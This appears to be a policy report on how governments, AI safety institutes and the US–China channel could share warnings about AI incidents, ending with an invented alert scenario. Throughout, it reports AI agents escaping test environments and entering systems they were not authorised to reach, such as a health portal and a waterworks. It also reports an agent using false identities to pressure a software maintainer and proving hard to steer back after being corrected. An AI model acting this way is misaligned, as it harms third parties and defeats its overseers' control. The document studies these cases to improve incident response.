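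In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security companies sample attack code ahead of its patches. Hackers had exploited flaws in its SharePoint software the month before, and Microsoft had attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state. Microsoft said that companies in countries that require firms to report flaws to their government would now get only a written description. Their customers may therefore get protection later than before. Microsoft has not shown publicly that any of these companies leaked the code, and China denies involvement in the attacks.

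Other states besides China both collect software flaws and use them. WannaCry contained code from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Microsoft publicly blamed the agency. In Australia, the authority that receives cyber reports is a signals intelligence agency. A foreign government deciding whether to send details of an AI agent's methods would reasonably want to know which other offices can read them and whether it can trust the answer.

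### Money and UN talks since 2025

Cyber exchanges depend on unreliable funding. In April 2025 the American contract for running the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number, almost ran out before CISA extended it. The main sharing centre for American state and local governments lost its federal money that year and began to charge its members. It has since passed 5,000 members, according to *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (2026), published by its parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security. That total doesn't show whether small towns dropped out because they could not pay.

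New grants have started to fill some gaps. The Common Good Cyber Fund, launched in 2025 with money from the British and Canadian governments, gives cyber-security non-profits multi-year support. The Internet Society Foundation presented it in February 2026 as a new global grant programme, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*. FIRST (2026) welcomed the fund's support for its training work.

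In the UN's talks on cyber security, a standing body called the Global Mechanism replaced a temporary working group that finished in 2025. At its first meeting, on 30 March 2026, delegations elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia objected to the procedure for choosing her, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). In July delegations discussed further work on the contact directory, one of the few things that governments on opposite sides of the talks still support. Russia wants to improve the directory, adopt binding agreements on information security and hold cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association.

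### What would carry over to AI

The contact list is the easiest part to copy. Services Australia's staff opened their public mailbox once a day, and a single ping test would have revealed this before OpenAI's email arrived. Existing cyber contacts alone would not be enough, because in the Medicare case the security staff focused on the cyber side and left out the AI Safety Institute. Each country would need a second contact who understands how AI agents behave, and a rule that whoever gets the message first calls the other.

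Governments could use the TLP labels for AI incident reports almost unchanged, and developers' security teams already know them. Trust between people takes longer to build. Chris Gibson, FIRST's chief executive, argues that the organisations that recover fastest have trusted networks before a crisis, according to SecurityBrief Asia. He was promoting FIRST's conferences, but the night Hutchins spent working with the FBI and Shadowserver supports his claim.

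AI incidents lack the simple signatures that let response teams exchange cyber incident data quickly. Every copy of WannaCry called the same domain, so all defenders could use the same piece of information. An AI agent can choose a different method for each target, so blocking one file would not stop it. OpenAI's agent failed at one Australian health body, then found a way around the blocks at another.

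Signatures would still help teams find where an agent has already been. A developer knows which addresses its test machines used and when. In the invented case, it could have given this information to national teams on 20 March. The Australian team could then have searched for the addresses and found the intrusion that the electricity distributor had missed. Shadowserver already delivers this kind of data to most of the world, so this step would need little more than the developer's consent. Agents that work through shared cloud services would cause false matches that analysts would have to remove. Existing exchanges can also track some criminal uses of AI. Censys, a company that scans the internet, and Shadowserver found thousands of exposed installations of AI-powered hacking tools, according to a November 2026 WIRED article excerpted by the Shadowserver Foundation.

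Anonymous reports are almost impossible when there are so few frontier developers. A report of an unreleased model escaping its test environment could come from only a few companies, and readers would soon guess which one. Software flaws are much more common. FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was about 59,400 new ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026), so a single flaw embarrasses its maker only briefly. AI developers may therefore share less than software makers do, although there are far fewer of them to persuade.

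Fixing an AI model also differs from patching software. Microsoft had a patch ready two months before WannaCry, but the difficulty was getting hospitals to install it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop a test or withdraw the model from every customer at once, which is much faster than patching 200,000 computers. Correcting the model's behaviour may take new training, which might not work. If anyone can download the model, withdrawing it achieves little, and a warning can only help others limit what the agent can reach.

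The hardest problem is that a useful report may reveal what a model can do. Analysts anywhere could capture and study WannaCry, so sharing a sample revealed little. But the full log of an agent's break-in could show a rival state how capable an unreleased model is, and might include a working method of attack. Governments could split the report, sending addresses and times to the CERTs under an AMBER label and the log, under a stricter label, to the few specialists who test such models.

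## Exchange between national AI safety institutes

Most of the specialists best placed to read the full log of an AI agent's break-in work at AI safety institutes. An international network already connects the institutes of nine countries and the EU. Their staff know one another and understand how models behave, so several authors have proposed that the network handle incidents too. Its founding statement mentioned incidents, but the members have since narrowed their work to testing methods.

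### How incidents disappeared from the network's texts

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the network of institutes arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination to come out of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. At the second summit, on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It declares a shared ambition to develop a network and lists steps that the signatories "may" take. These include sharing information about models, such as their capabilities, limitations and risks, and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The statement does not define an incident, and a government can monitor incidents without telling other governments about them.

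The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) notes that Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the members agreed to share research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, a list that does not include incidents.

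| Date | Text | Subject | What it says about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul statement | A common science of AI safety | Names monitoring them as a possible step |
| November 2024 | San Francisco commitments, as Thurnherr lists them | Research, test results, tools | Nothing |
| December 2025 | Announcement of the new name | Measurement and evaluation | Nothing |
| February 2026 | Points of consensus | How to run and report tests | Nothing |
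| July 2026 | First guidance document | Tests that software can grade | No section on them |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a "re-focus" that will help build public trust in AI. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" as the reasons for American participation, but not preventing accidents.

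In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for current and prospective outside evaluators. It does not cover tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the most relevant to escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach the same month. The document refers readers to other guides for agents, and the members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

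### A joint test in ten languages

The institutes mostly exchange methods. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers Inspect, a platform for running tests, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have each published advice for evaluators. The institutes also test models together, and presented their first joint test in San Francisco. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a multilingual evaluation that had already produced lessons for testing across languages and cultures.

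Singapore's institute led a larger exercise the following year. The participants chose two models that anyone can download and translated more than 6,000 prompts to test them in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, among them violent crime, breaches of privacy and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people checked them. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated grades did not always match those of the human reviewers. The participants concluded that such tests need translations that suit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

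These results are useful to a government whose citizens use chatbots in Malay. They were also easy to share, because the models were public and no one's systems had been at risk. An incident report may describe an unreleased model and a victim whose systems are still vulnerable, so the joint tests are weak evidence that the institutes could handle such a report.

The institutes have begun to discuss what to withhold. They listed the question as unresolved in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" to withhold dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. The same rule would suit incident reports, where an institute could describe what an agent did and leave out the working attack.

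### What incident reports would add

One of the clearest examples comes from a member institute, AISI, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July when the agent used false identities to press a software maintainer. AISI reported the episode on 4 August. Anthropic published the results of its own review on 23 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model had been given the task of retrieving data from a simulated network, and it turned to a real project when its first efforts failed. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

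Another institute preparing a similar test would want to know this beforehand so that it could cut the agent's internet access at the first sign of trouble instead of sending it a correction. AISI may have warned its counterparts privately, but an institute that relied on public accounts might wait 80 days, the time between the two publications.

Comparing reports from several countries would also help identify the source of an intrusion. On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada and apparently failed. The research group Transluce told the Canadian government about the attempts on 28 September. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. Australia's AI Safety Institute had learned on 19 September that an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June.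 Both countries belong to the network, and a short description sent to Ottawa that day would have given Canadian officials a reason to search their records nine days earlier.

The best reason to involve the institutes as well as the CERTs is that they can turn an incident into a test. Participants at a workshop in May pointed out that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). An institute with access to the model could run the same task a hundred times and measure how often the agent escapes. Its counterparts could then give the task to other developers' models. The institutes' joint tests have already given them practice in running one test in several countries.

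### Which institutes can demand a report

The EU's AI Office is the only member of the AI safety institute network with a clear legal power to obtain incident reports from frontier developers. It enforces the AI Act, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists regulation as the office's first function. The institutes generally have no direct regulatory power, though this varies by country, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

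AISI depends on what its director, Henry de Zoete, calls "long-standing arrangements" with developers. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though it may lack the power to compel them. It is also unclear whether the American institute would see the reports.

There is therefore a gap between the office that can demand reports and the institutes that do most of the testing. Britain could close its part of this gap domestically. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed an incident reporting system that would pass early warnings of larger harms to the safety institute. The Australian institute's nine-day wait in the Medicare case shows why a rule should require that such warnings be passed on.

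### Washington and Britain's early access

In September 2026 AISI lost part of the access its work depends on. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which had not happened with an Anthropic model before. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold these models back from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy was newer than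 the official suggested or American testers had gone first.

The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access (Reuters, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

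The dispute was about access to models, but the same companies would supply incident reports. A request was enough to stop the access, without any new law, and Britain had no legal right to object. A similar request could stop an incident channel that relied on the goodwill of American developers. A pause of 19 days, the time between the releases and the Telegraph's story, would only delay a learning exchange, but it would make an alert channel useless while it lasted. The reports of the reversal mention only Britain, which has the best-funded institute and a minister who lobbied for the change, and so had much more to bargain with than Kenya would have had.

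The US government has less reason to withhold incident reports than unreleased models. A report on a closed breach gives a foreign government far less than a week of access to the model would, and American agencies would want the same warnings in return. The institutes could still reduce the risk that the US withholds them by building the exchange on reports that do not need American consent. Australia owns the records of the break-in at its portal. AISI runs its own tests, although its agreements with developers may limit what it can share. The AI Office receives reports under European law, which determines whether it may share them abroad.

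### Proposals for an incident role

Most proposals to give the network a role in incidents were written before these events. The Future Society, a think tank, sets out the fullest version in *Safer together*, a summary of a report it published before the 2024 San Francisco meeting. The institutes would agree on protocols for sharing data, evaluating a failed system together and contacting one another in an emergency. Some might specialise in incident response while others concentrated on testing. A secretariat would coordinate the work, and it could rotate between members, stay in one country or sit inside an organisation such as the OECD. The Future Society warned that political shifts could lead institutes to stop cooperating, so relying too heavily on a partner could be harmful, and the September dispute bore this out.

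Adan and colleagues propose starting with a shared definition of an incident. A later, more institutional network could have an information clearing house and secure exchange protocols. They compare these with the arrangements that let national financial intelligence units share information about money laundering. They also suggest permanent seats on the secretariat for the most experienced institutes, probably the British and American ones. After September, other members might want assurance that a permanent seat would not bring control over what the secretariat sends out.

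Thurnherr is more cautious. She argues that the institutes should share information only if it is not proprietary and a leak would not help someone build more powerful systems or threaten national security. They should keep information that fails either test from the network, though they could perhaps share it with a trusted ally, and they should decide unclear cases individually. Under these tests, the institutes should share incident definitions with the network but not detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, which could reveal weaknesses that thieves might use to steal a model. She is open to sharing less detailed versions of those reports.

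Her example concerns attacks on AI companies. Her test gives different answers when a company's agent attacks somebody else, because the weakness is the victim's. A summary of the Medicare breach, sent after Services Australia had closed the portal, would have contained little proprietary information and little of use to an attacker, so by her test the institutes should have shared it. The agent's full log is a harder case because it might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

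Singapore belongs to the network, but its prime minister proposed his incident-reporting pilot at the October leaders' meeting. The Straits Times reported that he wants participants to agree first on categories of incident and what information to share, then on how to collect and exchange it securely. The institutes' staff could do much of the work of defining the categories and the information to share, and the pilot would not have to wait for all ten members to agree.

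### Are testing bodies suited to the job?

The network's *Mission statement* (2024) calls the institutes "technical organisations". They are not regulators, and they cannot force a company to report incidents, answer questions or fix anything. CERTs usually cannot force anyone to act either, yet they exchange data every day. The institutes could leave collection to each country's receiving authority and analyse the reports it sends them. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) makes a broader case for dividing work, based on how the internet is run. One organisation develops the internet's technical standards, others manage its numbers region by region, and common protocols connect them. Komaitis would build expertise in many countries, because governments otherwise depend on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

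It is more worrying that companies might stop cooperating. Adan and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results will be shared further, and Thurnherr adds that companies could withhold information that no law obliges them to give. The danger is greatest for AISI, which has the most access to lose. Clear limits on what it passes on would help. Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also promised some independent testing and early warnings by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security with six governments (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The objection would be much weaker if more governments required reports by law, as Thurnherr acknowledges, because the institutes would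 then depend less on goodwill.

China is not a member, so the network would miss incidents known only to Chinese developers and officials. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting Chinese researchers and university centres as associates or observers. That would bring in expertise but probably few reports. China has no specialised central body for AI safety, and many of its best technical experts work at private institutes with no power to inspect a developer's logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The American institute also seems unlikely to welcome Chinese members while it sees the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. A more realistic first step, suggested in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), is for rivals to agree on a common definition of an incident and then monitor incidents separately.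 Their records would at least be comparable if they later decided to exchange them.

The institutes also differ greatly in size. Delo reports that the American one has about $15 million a year and the British one nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Smaller members may have too few staff to analyse a complicated log, or too little security to store one safely. Adan and colleagues would give full access only to members with strong cyber-security and offer the rest selected material. A small institute could still receive a two-page warning and call its national CERT at very little cost. It could also report what happens in its own country, which larger institutes cannot replace by spending more.

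## The United States–China incident channel

The AI safety institutes' network cannot carry warnings between the United States and China, but the two governments have agreed to set up their own alert channel. The American commitment, made in September 2026, is one sentence long, and by early December neither government had explained how the channel would work.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them near San Francisco. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI and wanted to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the UN should be the main forum for governing the technology. There was no joint statement and no second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed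 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports.

The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai said that trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI, whereas diplomats and science officials had handled the earlier round. They saw this as practical because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable channel. But a tariff dispute could disrupt the warnings too.

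On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and he presented the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one closing sentence and did not mention the proposal.

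Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet published late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Both governments confirmed the incident channel on 26 September, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

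The difference in names may not matter much, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But if an American official later reads "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced models, a Chinese counterpart could reasonably expect warnings about many more systems than the American would report.

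Bessent said at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the two countries were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also wanted to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he also hoped to compare norms for testing models. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke in general terms about carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and expanding cooperation in trade and technology.

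Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for stronger communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. As in September, the American account was more specific, and there is no joint text to confirm that the Chinese side accepted the details.

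UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, with Bessent and He in charge. No public account of the meeting had appeared by early December, so it is not known whether it took place or settled anything. The meeting was scheduled for a bad time. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Washington announced plans on 25 November for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods, and that China reserved the right to respond. The officials may have met privately, or put the subject off until Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

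### What the two governments have left open

The governments have agreed that there will be a channel and that either side may use it, but not on what should trigger a message. In September, Bessent spoke of national security events, a test that depends on the harm to the country receiving the warning. In November, he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, a test that depends on where the model came from. If an American model leaked Chinese medical records, the incident might meet the November test but not the September one.

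Outside specialists have suggested more precise triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian Medicare breach would have met Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Triolo's trigger would lead to many more messages, some about trivial intrusions, but it could alert governments to an agent before it caused serious harm.

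Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits the first kind of incident much better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. It might, however, warn the other side about criminals who are misusing a model made in its own country.

Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. China would probably need a new body, as it has no central safety institute. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would therefore need a duty officer who can judge technical messages and alert the right people at any hour. Treasury Secretary Bessent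 and Vice-Premier He can lead a dialogue, but they cannot monitor the channel around the clock.

There is no published message format either. Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. That may be enough for an urgent alert, since the recipient mainly needs to know where to look.

The duties of the receiving government are unknown. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical accident could look like an attack. At a minimum, the receiving government could promise to acknowledge each message and report back on what it finds.

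No public proposal covers false or late warnings. A government that expects public criticism for every mistake will wait until it is certain, as OpenAI did in August. The two governments would do better to allow corrections without penalty and to require each message to state when the sender first knew of the incident, which would at least make delays visible.

### A channel carries only what each government knows

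Even a well-staffed channel would not help with an incident that neither government knew about, and the US government still depends largely on developers choosing to report incidents.

To strengthen their controls, the companies that signed the White House accord must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The controls are partly meant to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. They may well prevent some incidents, but an auditor who finds one has no stated duty to tell the government.

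China's rules leave the opposite gap because they apply to the operator of the harmed network. The Chinese government would probably hear quickly about an American AI agent in a Chinese power company's network, but perhaps not about a Chinese agent in an American company's network.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident notices (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). If China adopted his advice as a rule that covered harm abroad, Beijing would have far more incident reports to send. That would probably improve the channel more than any detail of its technical design.

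Governments could also use the channel to ask questions. A Chinese official could send Washington the addresses of an unfamiliar intruder and ask whether an American company recognised them. Washington would then have a reason to call the developers, which is easier than waiting for them to come forward. But asking would reveal that Beijing had detected the intruder, which an intelligence agency might prefer to keep secret.

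A channel that works after the event also leaves open how to prevent incidents. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), calls the channel a good first step and wants the governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent has also shown interest in pre-release checks, but the United States has no general law requiring them, so its negotiators would be offering China something the country doesn't yet require at home.

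### Why each side holds back

A detailed report can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and this risk is greatest between rivals. Bessent told CNBC that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who holds that view will not want to send Beijing the log of a successful break-in.

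Export controls could also make it awkward for China to send a full warning. Washington restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November it tightened the rules on renting them through data centres abroad. If a Chinese developer's agent ran on such rented chips, an honest report of where it ran could lead to an American investigation of the company, so the Chinese duty officer might leave out the address that the American side needs most.

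The dispute over chips also weakens the political case for cooperation. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks on AI excluded export controls on chips and the machines that make them. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules. In Global Times, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the frictions it had introduced. Beijing could still send a warning, but the dispute makes the channel look like something the Americans get without giving anything in return.

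Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that some Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China made with 28 countries in July. The explanation is weak because the July break-in at Hugging Face gave Washington an obvious safety reason to talk. But officials who believe it may try to get something in return for each alert.

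American companies have grievances too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models to train their own models. This practice, known as distillation, lets a developer cheaply copy some of the abilities of a rival's model. A company that thinks Chinese rivals are copying its models will be reluctant to share any incident report that might reach them through Beijing, even one of little use for training a model.

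Admitting to an intrusion is also dangerous. Both countries hack foreign networks for intelligence, and a country caught doing so might well claim that an AI system did it by accident. The government that receives a warning may therefore not believe it, in which case the warning will only have confirmed where the intruder came from. Staying silent is similarly risky, because the victim may find the intruder anyway and will then have no innocent explanation for it.

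Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited result may already be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side sees a risk in helping the other. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Events in November mostly support his view. The main addition was an understanding on military AI, but neither government has explained how it would apply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

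Some Chinese specialists are more hopeful. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. The Chinese experts who spoke with Gong in Hong Kong opposed calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, but were open to working with the United States on safety. One of them, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. An agent that leaves its test environment fits that description fairly well, so a channel limited to such incidents might fit both his position and Washington's.

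A modest start may be the best way to test McGuire's limit. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for the two governments to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in its title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Regular contact would help most with getting warnings believed, because a duty officer is more likely to trust a warning from an office that has sent accurate ones before.

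### Four precedents

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive and translate. The hotline carried text rather than voice, so neither leader had to respond on the spot. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour. During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why.

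That message explained an alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusion, as an AI alert would have to do. The hotline worked because it was always staffed and its messages went to people with the power to act, but it had no rule about what had to be reported. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added one, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would need both a line and a rule about what to report.

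The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement addressed harassment and occasional collisions between American and Soviet warships. It required captains to keep clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. It also set up signals and a yearly review at which naval officers discussed complaints. Officers on both sides faced the same dangers, and keeping the reviews among professionals helped them continue when political relations were poor. AI engineers in both countries also share an interest in keeping control of their agents. But a captain could see which ship had come too close, while the victim of an AI agent often cannot tell where it came from, so a yearly review of AI incidents would have to rely much more on what each side chose to admit.

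The **2015 cyber hotline** is the closest precedent in subject, and a discouraging one. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed to it along with a promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. It was meant for problems in handling requests about cybercrime investigations, and it depended on regular meetings between ministers. Those meetings lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened, and in 2018 an American official accused China of breaking the promise. No important use of the hotline is publicly known. A hotline that depends on one political dialogue can easily lapse with it. The AI channel has the same weakness, since trade officials lead the talks on it and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

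On 4 February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the existing secure line, but Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials tend to see such lines as safety measures that should work regardless of politics, while China has at times withheld contact when angry.

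An AI channel should therefore not depend on anyone agreeing to take a call. A written message arrives even if the other side is angry, and a duty officer can pass on the technical details while the politicians refuse to speak. The recipient might still ignore the message, but would have the addresses to check.

Military contacts between the two countries have improved since the balloon crisis. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A planned memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. The working groups could give the AI channel some experienced staff and tested equipment, but an alert about a company's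 agent might look like a military matter if it came from a defence ministry.

### An invented alert

Suppose the channel is open in February 2027. An American developer is testing an agent in its own systems, and the agent gets into the network of a company that runs a Chinese city's waterworks. The governments have left most of the channel's rules open, so this example has to assume them.

| Part of the channel | Status in December 2026 | Rule in the invented case |
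|---|---|---|
| The line itself | Settled in principle | A text link, open day and night |
| Trigger | Proposed: "serious" incidents, with no published threshold | Any unauthorised access to the other country's critical infrastructure, even if unconfirmed |
| Staff | Unknown | One duty officer in each capital, with engineers on call |
| Content of a message | Unknown | Addresses, times, what to look for, whether the agent is still running, when the sender first knew, how certain it is |
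| Receiver's duties | Unknown | Acknowledge within 30 minutes and report back within a day |
| False or late warnings | Unknown | Correct them as soon as possible, without penalty |

The agent leaves its test environment on Tuesday 9 February, during China's Spring Festival holiday, when many offices have few staff. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington.

| Washington time | Beijing time | Event |
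|---|---|---|
| Tue 5 a.m. | Tue 6 p.m. | The agent leaves its test environment and soon enters the water company's network |
| 8 a.m. | 9 p.m. | The company notices logins from American addresses and tells the Chinese authorities that it suspects an attack |
| 10 a.m. | 11 p.m. | The developer's staff notice the escape and stop the test |
| 11.30 a.m. | Wed 12.30 a.m. | The developer calls the American duty officer |
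| Noon to 2 p.m. | 1 to 3 a.m. | American officials argue about whether to send a warning |
| 2 p.m. | 3 a.m. | Washington sends the first message |
| 2.20 p.m. | 3.20 a.m. | The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it |
| 3 p.m. | 4 a.m. | Chinese engineers match the addresses in the message with those in the company's report |
| 3.30 p.m. | 4.30 a.m. | The company blocks two accounts that the agent had created and runs its pumps by hand |
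| 5 p.m. | 6 a.m. | Beijing asks whether the agent has stopped, whether a person directed it and whether it entered other networks |
| 7 p.m. | 8 a.m. | Washington answers the first two questions and says it is still checking the third |
| 11 p.m. | Wed noon | Washington adds a Chinese university to the list of victims |
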